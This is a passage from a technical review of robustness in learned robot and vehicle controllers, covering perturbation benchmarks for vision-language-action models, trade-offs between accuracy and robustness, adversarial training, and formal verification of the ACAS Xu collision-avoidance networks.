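The researchers also added up errors over several time steps to single out lasting ones, and they gave more weight to errors at high speed. Neither change improved the correlation.

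*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Its networks controlled speed as well as steering, on 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometres. The driving score was the share of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. Across 82 versions of the networks, the left-straight-right measure correlated with this score at only 0.22, and the best existing measure reached about 0.61.

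Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an ordinary average says little about rare, difficult moments. Aich and colleagues give more weight to inputs on which the network is uncertain. They run it several times on the same input with different units randomly switched off, and take the variance of its commands, $s_i$, as the uncertainty. Their measure is

$$\sum_t \beta_t\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_t(i),$$

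where $\ell_t(i)$ is an ordinary error on input $i$, such as the squared or absolute error, and $\beta_t$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable weights. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, about 13% higher than the best earlier measure. With several separately trained networks in place of the switched-off units, it was 0.80.

Part of the gain may come from tuning, since a combination of errors with adjustable weights has an advantage over any single error. Some of the 82 versions were the same network driving with 10–30% of its units switched off, so the correlation partly reflects deliberately damaged networks. The measure also gives little weight to high-confidence mistakes.

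In tests with small robot vehicles, the new measure had the highest correlations in a controlled indoor setting, but on a longer outdoor route the plain absolute error correlated better with the driving score. Aich and colleagues have not yet tested a full-sized car.

### Robot arms and the LIBERO benchmark

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Engineers usually start from a network already trained on images and text, then train it to copy human demonstrations. Some models predict continuous commands by regression, while others generate commands step by step from random noise or as a sequence of symbols.

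Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Most results cover 40 tasks in four groups, which emphasise spatial relations, objects, goals and longer sequences of actions. Each task has 50 demonstrations. A standard test runs the model from up to 50 starting states per task, and a program checks whether the arm reaches the goal.

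The clean LIBERO score is the share of tasks the controller completes in closed loop, rather than a regression error. It includes the feedback that an open-loop test leaves out, so it should predict behaviour under perturbation better.

Even the error that training minimises predicts success rates poorly. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of one robot model on RoboTwin, a benchmark with two-armed tasks. Two versions had final average training errors of 0.000955 and 0.000958, but succeeded in 85.5% and 83.8% of 10,000 runs. Two others had errors of about 0.0011 and succeeded in 80.6% and 83.8%. The researchers trained each version only once, so another training run might change the order.

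Clean LIBERO scores now barely separate the leading models. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), all six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a LIBERO test repeats a training task's instruction, scene, objects and goal, and only shifts the objects slightly. A model can therefore score well by repeating the motions it learned for that task.

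### Two perturbed versions of LIBERO

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested ten models with one kind of change at a time: the camera view, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. The results for four of the models, as percentages of runs completed, show that the clean score is a poor guide to performance under these changes.

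| Model | Clean | Camera view | Arm's starting position | Image noise | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |

The second and third models differ by 0.1 points on clean runs and by 26 points with image noise. The paper's main finding, a fall from 95% to below 30%, applies to the most damaging changes, mainly those to the camera and the starting position. Some of these changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera moves to as much as twice its original distance and swings 15 to 75 degrees around the scene.

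A camera on the arm's wrist helps because its close view of the object changes little when the room camera moves or the lighting changes. Three models with wrist cameras still completed 43–67% of their runs when the room camera was blacked out, but almost none when both cameras were.

Perturbations also did more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose that one perturbation leaves 80% of successful runs intact and another leaves 50%. If their effects were independent, the two together would leave 40%. Fei and colleagues consistently found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often under combined perturbations than this rule predicts.

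LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the background and the task itself. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$, which all scored above 90% on the clean tasks. When the objects' positions or the task changed, the success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to 0%. The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ did somewhat better, succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks when the positions changed.

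### Changes that should and should not alter the motion

These benchmarks mix changes that call for opposite responses.

| What changes | Correct motion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The input only | Unchanged | Image noise, lighting, camera view, rewording |
| The physical starting state | Different, with the same goal | An object in a new place, a new starting position for the arm |
| The goal | Different | An instruction that names another object |

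As with the lane-keeping car, too little sensitivity can be harmful. If an object moves and the arm's motion stays the same, the arm will miss it.

Many of the failures in LIBERO-PRO were of this kind. Models reached for the place where an object had stood in the demonstrations, even after the researchers had removed the object. They also made almost the same motion when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

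High scores with reworded instructions can be misleading, because rewording has little effect on a model that largely ignores its instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT did in LIBERO-Plus. It completed 81.5% of its runs with reworded instructions, but it did about as well on the object tasks with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the model almost always failed, often by fetching the original object.

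An overall average can conceal complete failure on some types of perturbation. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO even though it completes none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The paper also reports that the public results for changed tasks depend on which instruction the test program passes to the model. On the public leaderboard, $\pi_{0.5}$ completes about 1% of the changed tasks, but it completed 26% in a separate evaluation that used the instruction stored with each changed task. Some of the reported failures may therefore come from the test program, since a model can't carry out a new task if it receives the old instruction.

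Singh and Kanjilal trained a model on demonstrations with rearranged objects and gave it a separate list of object positions computed from the camera image. It completed 55% of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, compared with at most 11% for six earlier models on the leaderboard. To check that the model used the positions, they shuffled them among the objects without changing the images. The success rate on the object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they instead moved the target object by 28 centimetres and gave the model correct positions, it succeeded in 86.5% of runs.

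Newer models do not necessarily behave correctly under perturbed inputs. The model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) completed 98.4% of clean runs, but only 8.8% of runs with moved objects and 5.0% of runs with changed tasks.

### Faults elsewhere in the loop

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 perturbations to the images, the instruction, the arm's reported position, the execution of commands and the scene. Each perturbation had three strengths. With five starting states for each of the 40 tasks, each model had 13,200 perturbed runs and 200 clean runs, for a total of 93,800 across all seven.

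Two of the models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each completed 95.00% of the clean runs. On perturbed runs they completed 57.38% and 49.67%, a difference of 7.71 points. With only 200 clean runs per model, their true clean success rates could differ by about four points but are unlikely to differ by nearly eight.

The gap was much larger for some individual perturbations. Chen and colleagues measured the share of its clean success rate that each model kept under perturbation. When the instruction included unrelated clauses, this share ranged from 0.4% to 72% across models. Under motion blur, it ranged from 2% to 69%. Delays in carrying out commands harmed every model, and at the longest delay, five time steps, the models kept between 16% and 45% of their clean success rate.

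In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's hardware and set-up. They tested nine models in 881,500 runs. For the eight models tested on all four groups of tasks, average success was 93.2% on clean runs, 91.4% at the mildest of five perturbation levels, 76.7% at the third and 50.9% at the strongest.

The two benchmarks gave different results for errors in the arm's reported position. In LIBERO-MOR, errors of 1 to 5 centimetres, with rotation errors of 5 to 15 degrees, reduced the models' success to 39% of its clean level on average. Cui and colleagues used errors of 0.2 to 5 centimetres and 0.5 to 8 degrees and found no loss. Both studies included OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$.

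The larger rotations may explain part of this, but the test set-up probably matters too. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT was unaffected when only the model received the false position. When the low-level controller that moves the arm also received it, an error of 2 centimetres cut success from 96% to 47%. In LIBERO-MOR, even the least harmful of the 22 perturbations reduced the models' success by more than a fifth of its clean level on average, and some losses did not grow as the perturbation got stronger, so something other than the intended perturbation may have lowered those scores.

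LIBERO-RIG also shows that training against one kind of perturbation may not help with another. Fei and colleagues had retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under LIBERO-Plus perturbations. This raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a changed camera view from 55.6% to 92.8%. In LIBERO-RIG, the retrained model again did better than the original when the room camera changed. But when a calibration error rotated every commanded motion, it completed 66% of its runs, about the same as the original model's 67%. This error does not alter the camera image, so training on altered images does not train the model to correct it.

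In other tests, the conditions change while the arm is moving. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares 17 models on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before a run and 20 made during it. The changes during a run lowered success rates by an average of 26.5 percentage points. FastWAM succeeded more often than $\pi_{0.5}$ on clean runs (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often when conditions changed during the run (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

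The timing of a change also matters. LingBot-VA, another of the models, completed 57% of its runs when the place where it had to put the object changed before the run, but only 29% when it changed during the run. Camera changes had the opposite effect. The model completed 6% of its runs when the camera moved beforehand and 61% when it moved during the run, probably because it had already completed part of the task with a familiar view.

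### Models that keep about 80%

By autumn 2026, several models did much better on LIBERO-Plus than those of 2025. Ma and colleagues tested a model trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It completed 96.75% of clean runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. The LIBERO-Plus score was higher than OpenVLA-OFT's, even after OpenVLA-OFT was retrained on perturbed runs. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) scored 99.0% and 82.5%, also without training on the perturbed tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% and 87.8% after fine-tuning on the benchmark's official demonstrations.

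*NF-VLA* and *Leap-VLA*, both from November 2026, report lower scores of 72.6% and 69.2% without training on perturbed tasks. Leap-VLA's score fell from 80.4% on the easiest variants to 53.3% on the hardest.

The model that Ma and colleagues tested still failed much more often under perturbation, in 20% of runs compared with about 3% of clean ones. It completed about 95% of runs with changed lighting, but only 66% with a changed camera view and 61% when the arm started in a different position, both familiar weak points.

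Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, suggest that the improvement may come from training networks to also predict features of images recorded later in the demonstration. With one network design, this raised the clean score from 90.2% to 96.75% and the LIBERO-Plus score from 61.35% to 79.95%. Their best model reached 81.14%. These scores come from a fixed sample of 1,506 variants.

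Another pair of models in the same experiments had almost equal clean scores. One completed 95.25% of clean runs and 45.55% of perturbed runs, while the other completed 95.00% and 72.58%. The models differ in both design and training, so Yu and colleagues' results do not isolate the cause of the 27-point difference on perturbed runs.

These scores may somewhat overstate robustness, because developers can now compare designs on LIBERO-Plus before choosing one to publish. Repeated selection can favour designs that suit this benchmark's particular perturbations, even if the models never train on the perturbed tasks.

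### How far the averages reach

All 17 models in LIBERO-Pro2.0 and all seven in LIBERO-MOR succeeded substantially less often on perturbed inputs than on clean ones. But most of the models were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations for the same simulated arm, so they are not independent examples of learned controllers. The gap could be much larger or smaller on other machines.

An average also depends on how often each perturbation appears in the benchmark. In LIBERO-RIG, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored higher overall than the model X-VLA, although its clean score was slightly lower (96.9% against 97.6%). With the room camera turned, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 86.7% of its runs and X-VLA 32.9%. With the calibration error, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 75.1% and X-VLA 96.8%. If these were the only two faults, X-VLA would complete more runs on average when calibration errors made up more than about 71% of the faults.

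These benchmarks all use preset or random perturbations instead of searching for the most damaging one for each model, so they can miss the worst case. LIBERO-Plus also runs each variant only once.

As with the compressed driving networks, a perfect score does not rule out failures. The model that Ma and colleagues tested completed all 500 clean runs on the object tasks. If those runs were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that performs 1,000 such tasks a day would fail about six times daily.

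## Experiments and theory on whether robustness costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether training a controller on perturbed inputs as well as clean ones makes it less accurate on clean inputs. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that accuracy and robustness always conflict for one class of problems, but several later experiments improved both at once.

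### An estimator tuned to the wrong noise

The theorem concerns the estimator that tells a controller what state the machine is in. A camera measures part of the state with random errors. At each step, the estimator predicts the next state from a model of the machine and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

$$p=A\hat x_t,\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=p+K\,(y_{t+1}-Cp).$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $\hat x$ is the estimate, $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $C$ describes what the camera measures, and the gain $K$ sets how strongly the camera's measurements correct the prediction. The Kalman filter uses the gain that minimizes the estimate's mean squared error for a given variance of the camera's errors. Engineers estimate that variance from training data, so their value may be wrong when it rains.

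Take a single quantity with a variance of 1, and suppose that the model gives no useful prediction of it. The estimate is then $K$ times the measurement. If the camera's errors have variance $r$, the mean squared error is

$$(1-K)^2+K^2r .$$

In clear weather, with $r=0.25$, the best gain is 0.8, which gives an error of 0.20. A gain of 0.5 gives an error of 0.31. If rain raises $r$ to 1, the error rises to 0.68 with a gain of 0.8 but only to 0.50 with a gain of 0.5, so the estimator that was better in clear weather is now worse. The error grows with $r$ at a rate of $K^2$, and any gain below 0.8 reduces this rate but increases the error in clear weather.

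Al Makdah and colleagues prove more generally that as the permitted error rises from the Kalman filter's minimum to the error of an estimator that ignores the camera, the lowest achievable sensitivity to the noise variance strictly falls. The proof assumes a linear system with a known model, Gaussian noise and a constant gain, and it allows only the variance of the measurement errors to change. Sensitivity here means the average effect of that change, not the effect of the worst single error.

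They also simulated a vehicle that follows a path using camera measurements. A controller with the Kalman filter followed the path better than one with a robust estimator at the expected noise variance of 0.1, but worse at a variance of 2.5. The conflict also appeared in a test in the CARLA simulator, where camera errors from clear and rainy weather did not follow a bell curve.

Rearranging the formula for the robust gain shows that the robust estimator is a Kalman filter designed for a noisier camera. In the one-number example, 0.5 is the best gain for $r=1$. Accuracy and robustness conflict because the engineer has to choose one gain without knowing the noise variance. A car that could detect rain and switch gains would have an error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.50 in rain, the lowest possible in each case.

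An estimator can have low sensitivity and still have high error. An estimator that ignores the camera is the most robust by the theorem's measure, but its error is 1 in all weather conditions.

### How large the cost is

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, but Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculate limits on it for linear machines in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*. In their simplest case, the controller knows the state exactly, and both random disturbances and an adversary push the machine. The controller minimises the average of the squared state plus the squared command. The adversary tries to raise this average, but its objective subtracts $\gamma^2$ for each unit of squared push, so a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger adversary.

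They then remove the adversary and compare the robust controller's cost with that of the ordinary optimal controller. The extra cost is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the random disturbances and $\nu$ measures how easily commands can move the machine in its most stubborn direction.

In the one-variable machine $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+b\,u_t$, the performance lost to robustness depends strongly on the actuator's strength, $b$. In this example, $\gamma=5$ and the quadratic cost weights squared states and squared commands equally. With no adversary, the robust controller's cost is 0.1% higher than the optimal controller's when $b=1$ and 29% higher when $b=0.3$.

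Estimators show a similar trade-off. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (2021) finds that it becomes more severe when the measurements reveal less about the state. According to Lee and colleagues, weak actuators and uninformative sensors worsen each other's effects. Engineers may therefore be able to reduce the accuracy lost to robustness by improving the actuators or sensors.

### Adversarial training on real robots

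These results concern linear controllers that engineers compute from a model. For neural networks, the usual method is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with its most damaging perturbed version:

$$\min_\pi\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(\pi(y_i+\delta),\,u_i^*\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error that training minimises. Finding the exact maximum is usually too slow, so engineers approximate it with a few gradient steps.

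In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial training on a wheeled robot that follows a person at about a metre. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another takes 541 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR) and selects one of seven motions. Both networks are classifiers, unlike a regression-based controller.

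The researchers trained three versions of the gesture network, with pixel changes of up to 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 256. Over seven test scenarios, these versions misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures, respectively, in ways that changed the robot's mode.

The LiDAR network used a stricter variant based on interval arithmetic. This variant guarantees that the robot never chooses to drive forward when certain patterns of readings show an obstacle within 20 centimetres. Each successive safety level covers more patterns.

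| Training of the LiDAR network | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed every scenario, but an attack on its readings could make it choose to drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The scenarios contained no such attack, so they measured how much the guarantee reduced performance but not how well it protected against attacks.

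Some of the accuracy loss probably came from how the networks were trained. The level 3 network classified only 57% of its own training data correctly. The gesture networks trained on perturbed images classified only 52% and 33% of those images correctly, perhaps because the researchers adjusted only the last few layers. Because these networks fit their training data poorly, their results are weak evidence about what better training could achieve.

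Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, followed this up with 456 models, including larger networks and newer training methods. One task was a regression problem, predicting the road's curvature from a camera image. They then let each network drive in a simulator, again without attacks, 200 times in the seasons it had trained on and 200 times in autumn or at night. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar seasons without a crash. With the strongest adversarial training, no network drove safely. Among adversarially trained networks, larger ones drove better, but even they crashed more in unfamiliar conditions than networks with standard training.

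The researchers conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the benefit by an order of magnitude, but their results on the gesture task are more encouraging. The largest network, with 304 million parameters, reached 86% accuracy on new images after standard training but only 21% on attacked validation images. Ordinary adversarial training, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels, gave 47% on new images and 58% on attacked ones. When the researchers also perturbed the network's weights during training, these figures rose to 89% and 90%. Both methods used the same perturbation set, so robustness did not require the drop from 86% to 47%. A smaller network with standard training still had the highest clean accuracy, 94%, but got only 1% of the attacked images right.

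### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of robot arms mostly report small losses in accuracy. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adversarial training of only the part of OpenVLA that processes images reduced failures under two earlier attacks by 19.1% and 36.0%, while failures on clean inputs rose by 1.6%. The model in *RobustVLA* (2025) was trained against many kinds of perturbation and still completed 95.5% of clean runs, close to the $\pi_0$ model on which it was based. It also coped better with outside pushes, which it had not been trained on. Without a rule for dividing the training among the perturbations, robustness fell by 7.3%.

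These studies weaken the 2021 conclusion as a general claim, but they do not repeat its experiments. They use much larger, pretrained networks, and their clean tests closely resemble the training tasks. Robustness also remains limited. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied changes learned from adversarial training on some tasks to models for other tasks. This raised average success on a real robot arm from 20.3% to 45.8% in tests with printed patches designed to mislead it, so the arm still failed more than half the time.

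### A drone with a limit on its network's slope

An engineer can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training, as in the *Neural-ESO* experiments mentioned earlier, which used a landing drone. The network predicts the disturbance from air pushed back up by the ground, and a conventional observer corrects the prediction during flight, so the network does not issue the drone's commands itself. It was trained on landings over flat ground, and the changed condition was a slope near the landing area.

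| Lipschitz limit | Error over flat ground (cm) | Error near the slope (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |
| Observer alone, no network | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. Accuracy and robustness conflict only between limits of 0.5 and 1.0. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered both average errors, and raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 increased both.

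At a limit of 0.2, the network is too flat to represent the disturbance, and at 2.0 it amplifies sensor noise, which is present even in normal flight. Because the network's inputs include the previous thrust command, a steep network can also feed its own errors back into the loop. Some robustness therefore improves results even in a flight test under normal conditions, unlike in a comparison on clean recorded data.

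The evidence for the conflict is weak. If each entry comes from five landings, as the main results do, chance could explain the difference between 0.63 and 1.53 centimetres. The difference in spread is harder to attribute to chance. The landings near the slope were all similar with a limit of 0.5, but some must have been much worse than others with a limit of 1.0.

New data helped more than any choice of limit could be expected to. In fast flights near the ground, the drone's error was 4.09 centimetres with the original network and 1.91 centimetres with the observer alone. Retraining the network on 30 seconds of such flights reduced the error to 0.89 centimetres.

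### Training that improved both

Wang and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to copy the same expert. One minimised the ordinary copying error. The other sometimes perturbed the input in the most damaging direction, as estimated by a single gradient step, and penalised large weights. The perturbations and the penalty both tend to lower the network's Lipschitz constant.

| System | Copying method | Lipschitz constant | Safe without perturbation | Safe under attack |
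|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | Ordinary | 20.5 | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| Oscillator | Robust | 7.6 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | Ordinary | 12.1 | 97.6% | 91.6% |
| Three-variable system | Robust | 7.1 | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Cart and pole | Ordinary | 126.1 | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| Cart and pole | Robust | 72.5 | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Each percentage is the share of 500 starting states from which the system stayed within its limits. Without perturbation, the robust copies did worse only on the cart and pole, by two starting states. Robust copying also reduced the oscillator's total control effort under attack from 837 to 132. These figures measure only what the systems did, so the robust copies may still match the expert's commands less closely. The attacks used the same one-step method as the training, and a more thorough search might find worse cases.

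Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, improved a four-legged robot's controller by training a second network to make the robot fall. Although the controller had already learned to handle random disturbances and had worked well on difficult terrain, the second network found sequences of small errors that toppled the robot in simulation and in reality. The real robot withstood errors of up to 2 degrees in its sense of orientation but fell when they reached 3 degrees. Its ordinary orientation errors can come close to 3 degrees even on flat indoor ground.

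The researchers then retrained the controller with these attacks in 5% of its simulated practice. Afterwards, a newly trained adversary could not topple the robot with errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot's average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second on any of four terrains. The researchers warn that too many attacks during training can make a controller overcautious.

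Retraining may protect only against the kinds of failure the adversary has found. In a simpler simulation, Shi and colleagues first let the adversary push the robot from only one side and retrained the controller to withstand those pushes. A new adversary then toppled the robot by also pushing from the other side.

### When the conflict is real

Some conflicts remain however an engineer trains the network. If sensor errors let two true states, $a$ and $b$, produce the same reading $z$, a controller without memory gives the same command in both cases, so

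$$|u^*(a)-u^*(b)|\le|u^*(a)-\hat u(z)|+|\hat u(z)-u^*(b)| .$$

If the correct commands differ by $D$, the controller is wrong by at least $D/2$ in one of the two cases.

This limit alone does not conflict with clean accuracy. For an expert $u^*=-0.7x$ and a sensor error of up to 0.01, the unavoidable error is 0.007, and an exact copy of the expert never exceeds it. The two-sensor machine described earlier had no conflict either, since its balanced controller was as accurate on clean data as the lopsided one and far less sensitive.

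Robustness conflicts with accuracy on clean data when the correct command changes abruptly. For example, suppose a car must steer 10 degrees left if an obstacle is slightly to the right of its path, and 10 degrees right if it is slightly to the left, but its sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres. A controller that follows this rule exactly has no error on clean data, but a false reading can make its command wrong by 20 degrees. A controller that steers straight ahead whenever the obstacle appears within 5 centimetres of the centre is never wrong by more than 10 degrees, but it is wrong by 10 degrees on clean data in that zone and drives into the obstacle. More training data would not help, but a better sensor, a memory of earlier readings or an earlier decision might.

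The choice of perturbation set can create the same problem. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a robot-arm model to ignore coloured spotlights by randomly changing the colours in its training images, including complete changes of hue. On one group of simulated LIBERO tasks, this did not seem to reduce clean success, which was 89.8%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary model. Success under the most damaging spotlight rose from 0% to 93.2%. But the model had learned to ignore colour, and it did equally well on grey images.

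On a real arm that had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, this training cut clean success from 78.8% to 48.8%, about what random choice would give. Some of the perturbations made a red ball look blue, so the model could not both ignore them and choose the right ball. When Watanabe and colleagues kept hue fixed and varied only brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness, the new model succeeded in 95.0% of clean trials and 88.8% of trials under the spotlight.

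If the required command changes gradually and the perturbations include only changes that should not affect the command, a large loss of clean accuracy is more likely to come from how the controller was trained. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares two schedules for adding attacks to the training of simulated walking robots. A schedule that did not depend on the controller's progress reduced performance in normal conditions. One that adapted to the controller's progress raised a four-legged robot's score in normal conditions from 124.8 to 130.8, with about the same score under attack as the first schedule (118.5 against 117.7). Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, similarly attribute some overcautious behaviour to crude approximations of the worst case during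 training. Their method, which trains the controller more often on the simulated machines that are currently hardest for it, outperformed earlier robust training methods.

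## Proofs about trained networks and the systems they control

Training on perturbed inputs can make a controller more robust, but tests cover only the inputs someone tried, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated set. Proofs can establish three different things about a learned controller, illustrated here with the one-variable system $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ and the expert $u^*=-0.7x$.

| Subject of the proof | General form | Example |
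|---|---|---|
| Output range | For every input in a set, the command stays within a stated range | If $\lvert x\rvert\le1$, the command is between −0.7 and 0.7 |
| Copying error | For every input in a region, the copy's command is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's | If $\lvert x\rvert\le1$, the two commands differ by at most 0.01 |
| Closed loop | From every starting state in a set, the machine settles or stays safe | From any start with $\lvert x\rvert\le1$, the machine ends up within 0.02 of its target |

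A small error on clean test data does not guarantee any of these. The copy described earlier, with a rare fault at the target, will often show no error in a test, but its faulty command of about 1 violates all three examples.

A proof about the output range does not show that the closed loop is stable either. The controller $\hat u=+0.7x$ also keeps its command between −0.7 and 0.7, and it is no more sensitive to sensor errors than the expert. But it pushes the machine the wrong way, so the distance from the target grows by a factor of 1.9 at every step.

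A proof that bounds the copying error carries over to the closed loop if the expert's loop tolerates command errors of that size. But the loop can also be stable when the controller doesn't match the expert closely. For example, the controller $\hat u=-1.2x$ differs from the expert by up to 0.5 on this range, but brings the machine to its target in one step.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Researchers have tried to prove all three kinds of statement about networks for ACAS Xu and simplified versions of it. Julian and colleagues compressed the drone collision-avoidance tables into a single network, which engineers later replaced with 45 smaller ones that compute an answer faster. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the design of the 45 networks and an early attempt to verify them.

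The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Engineers divided the time into nine values and trained one network for each combination of time and previous advice, 45 in total. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

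Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a fault at an input between the tested ones.

### How Reluplex works

Once it is settled which ReLU units are on and which are off (outputting zero), the network is linear, and standard methods can find its largest output. The two-unit network from the discussion of sensitivity shows the idea:

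$$u=\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose that an engineer wants to prove that $u$ never exceeds 0.15 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each within 0.1 of their values at the point $(-0.05,0)$. There are four cases, depending on which of the two units are on. With both units off, $u$ is 0. With only the second on, $u$ is at most 0. With only the first on, $u=x_1+x_2$, which is at most 0.15. With both on, $u=2x_2$, but both can be on only if $x_2$ is no larger than $x_1$, which is at most 0.05, so $u$ is at most 0.1. These cases cover every input in the range, so the limit is proved.

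For 300 units this method could require checking $2^{300}$ cases, about $2\times10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their solver, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases in practice. It searches for an input that violates the property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds.

The solver treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to bring all variables within their limits, then repairs the units whose values are inconsistent. These repairs may push other variables out of their limits, so it repeats the process. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which often shows that a unit must be always on or always off. The solver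 splits a unit into two cases, one with it on and one with it off, only after it has needed repair five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the others.

| Property of the advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
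| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions): never "clear of conflict" | Both versions proved for 42 networks |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for the 1 network tested |

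They also proved three other properties, each for a single network. Checking the first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing. The failures of the second turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. But the counterexample to the last property showed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which engineers planned to correct by retraining.

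Reluplex can also prove that small input changes leave the advice unchanged. Katz and colleagues tried this at five input points of one network. At one of them, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the network's inputs alters the advice, but found a change of at most 0.05 that does. At another, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because the solver must then compare two copies of the network.

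All of these proofs concern the network's output range for the readings it receives. Suppose a property covers aircraft up to 1,800 feet away and the distance sensor can be off by 100 feet. The network may then receive a reading of 1,900 feet for an aircraft that is 1,800 feet away, and the proof does not apply to that reading. To cover sensor errors, an engineer has to prove the property for readings up to 1,900 feet. Even then, the proof does not show that following the network's advice prevents a collision, a question that Katz and colleagues left for later work.

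### Agreement with the lookup tables

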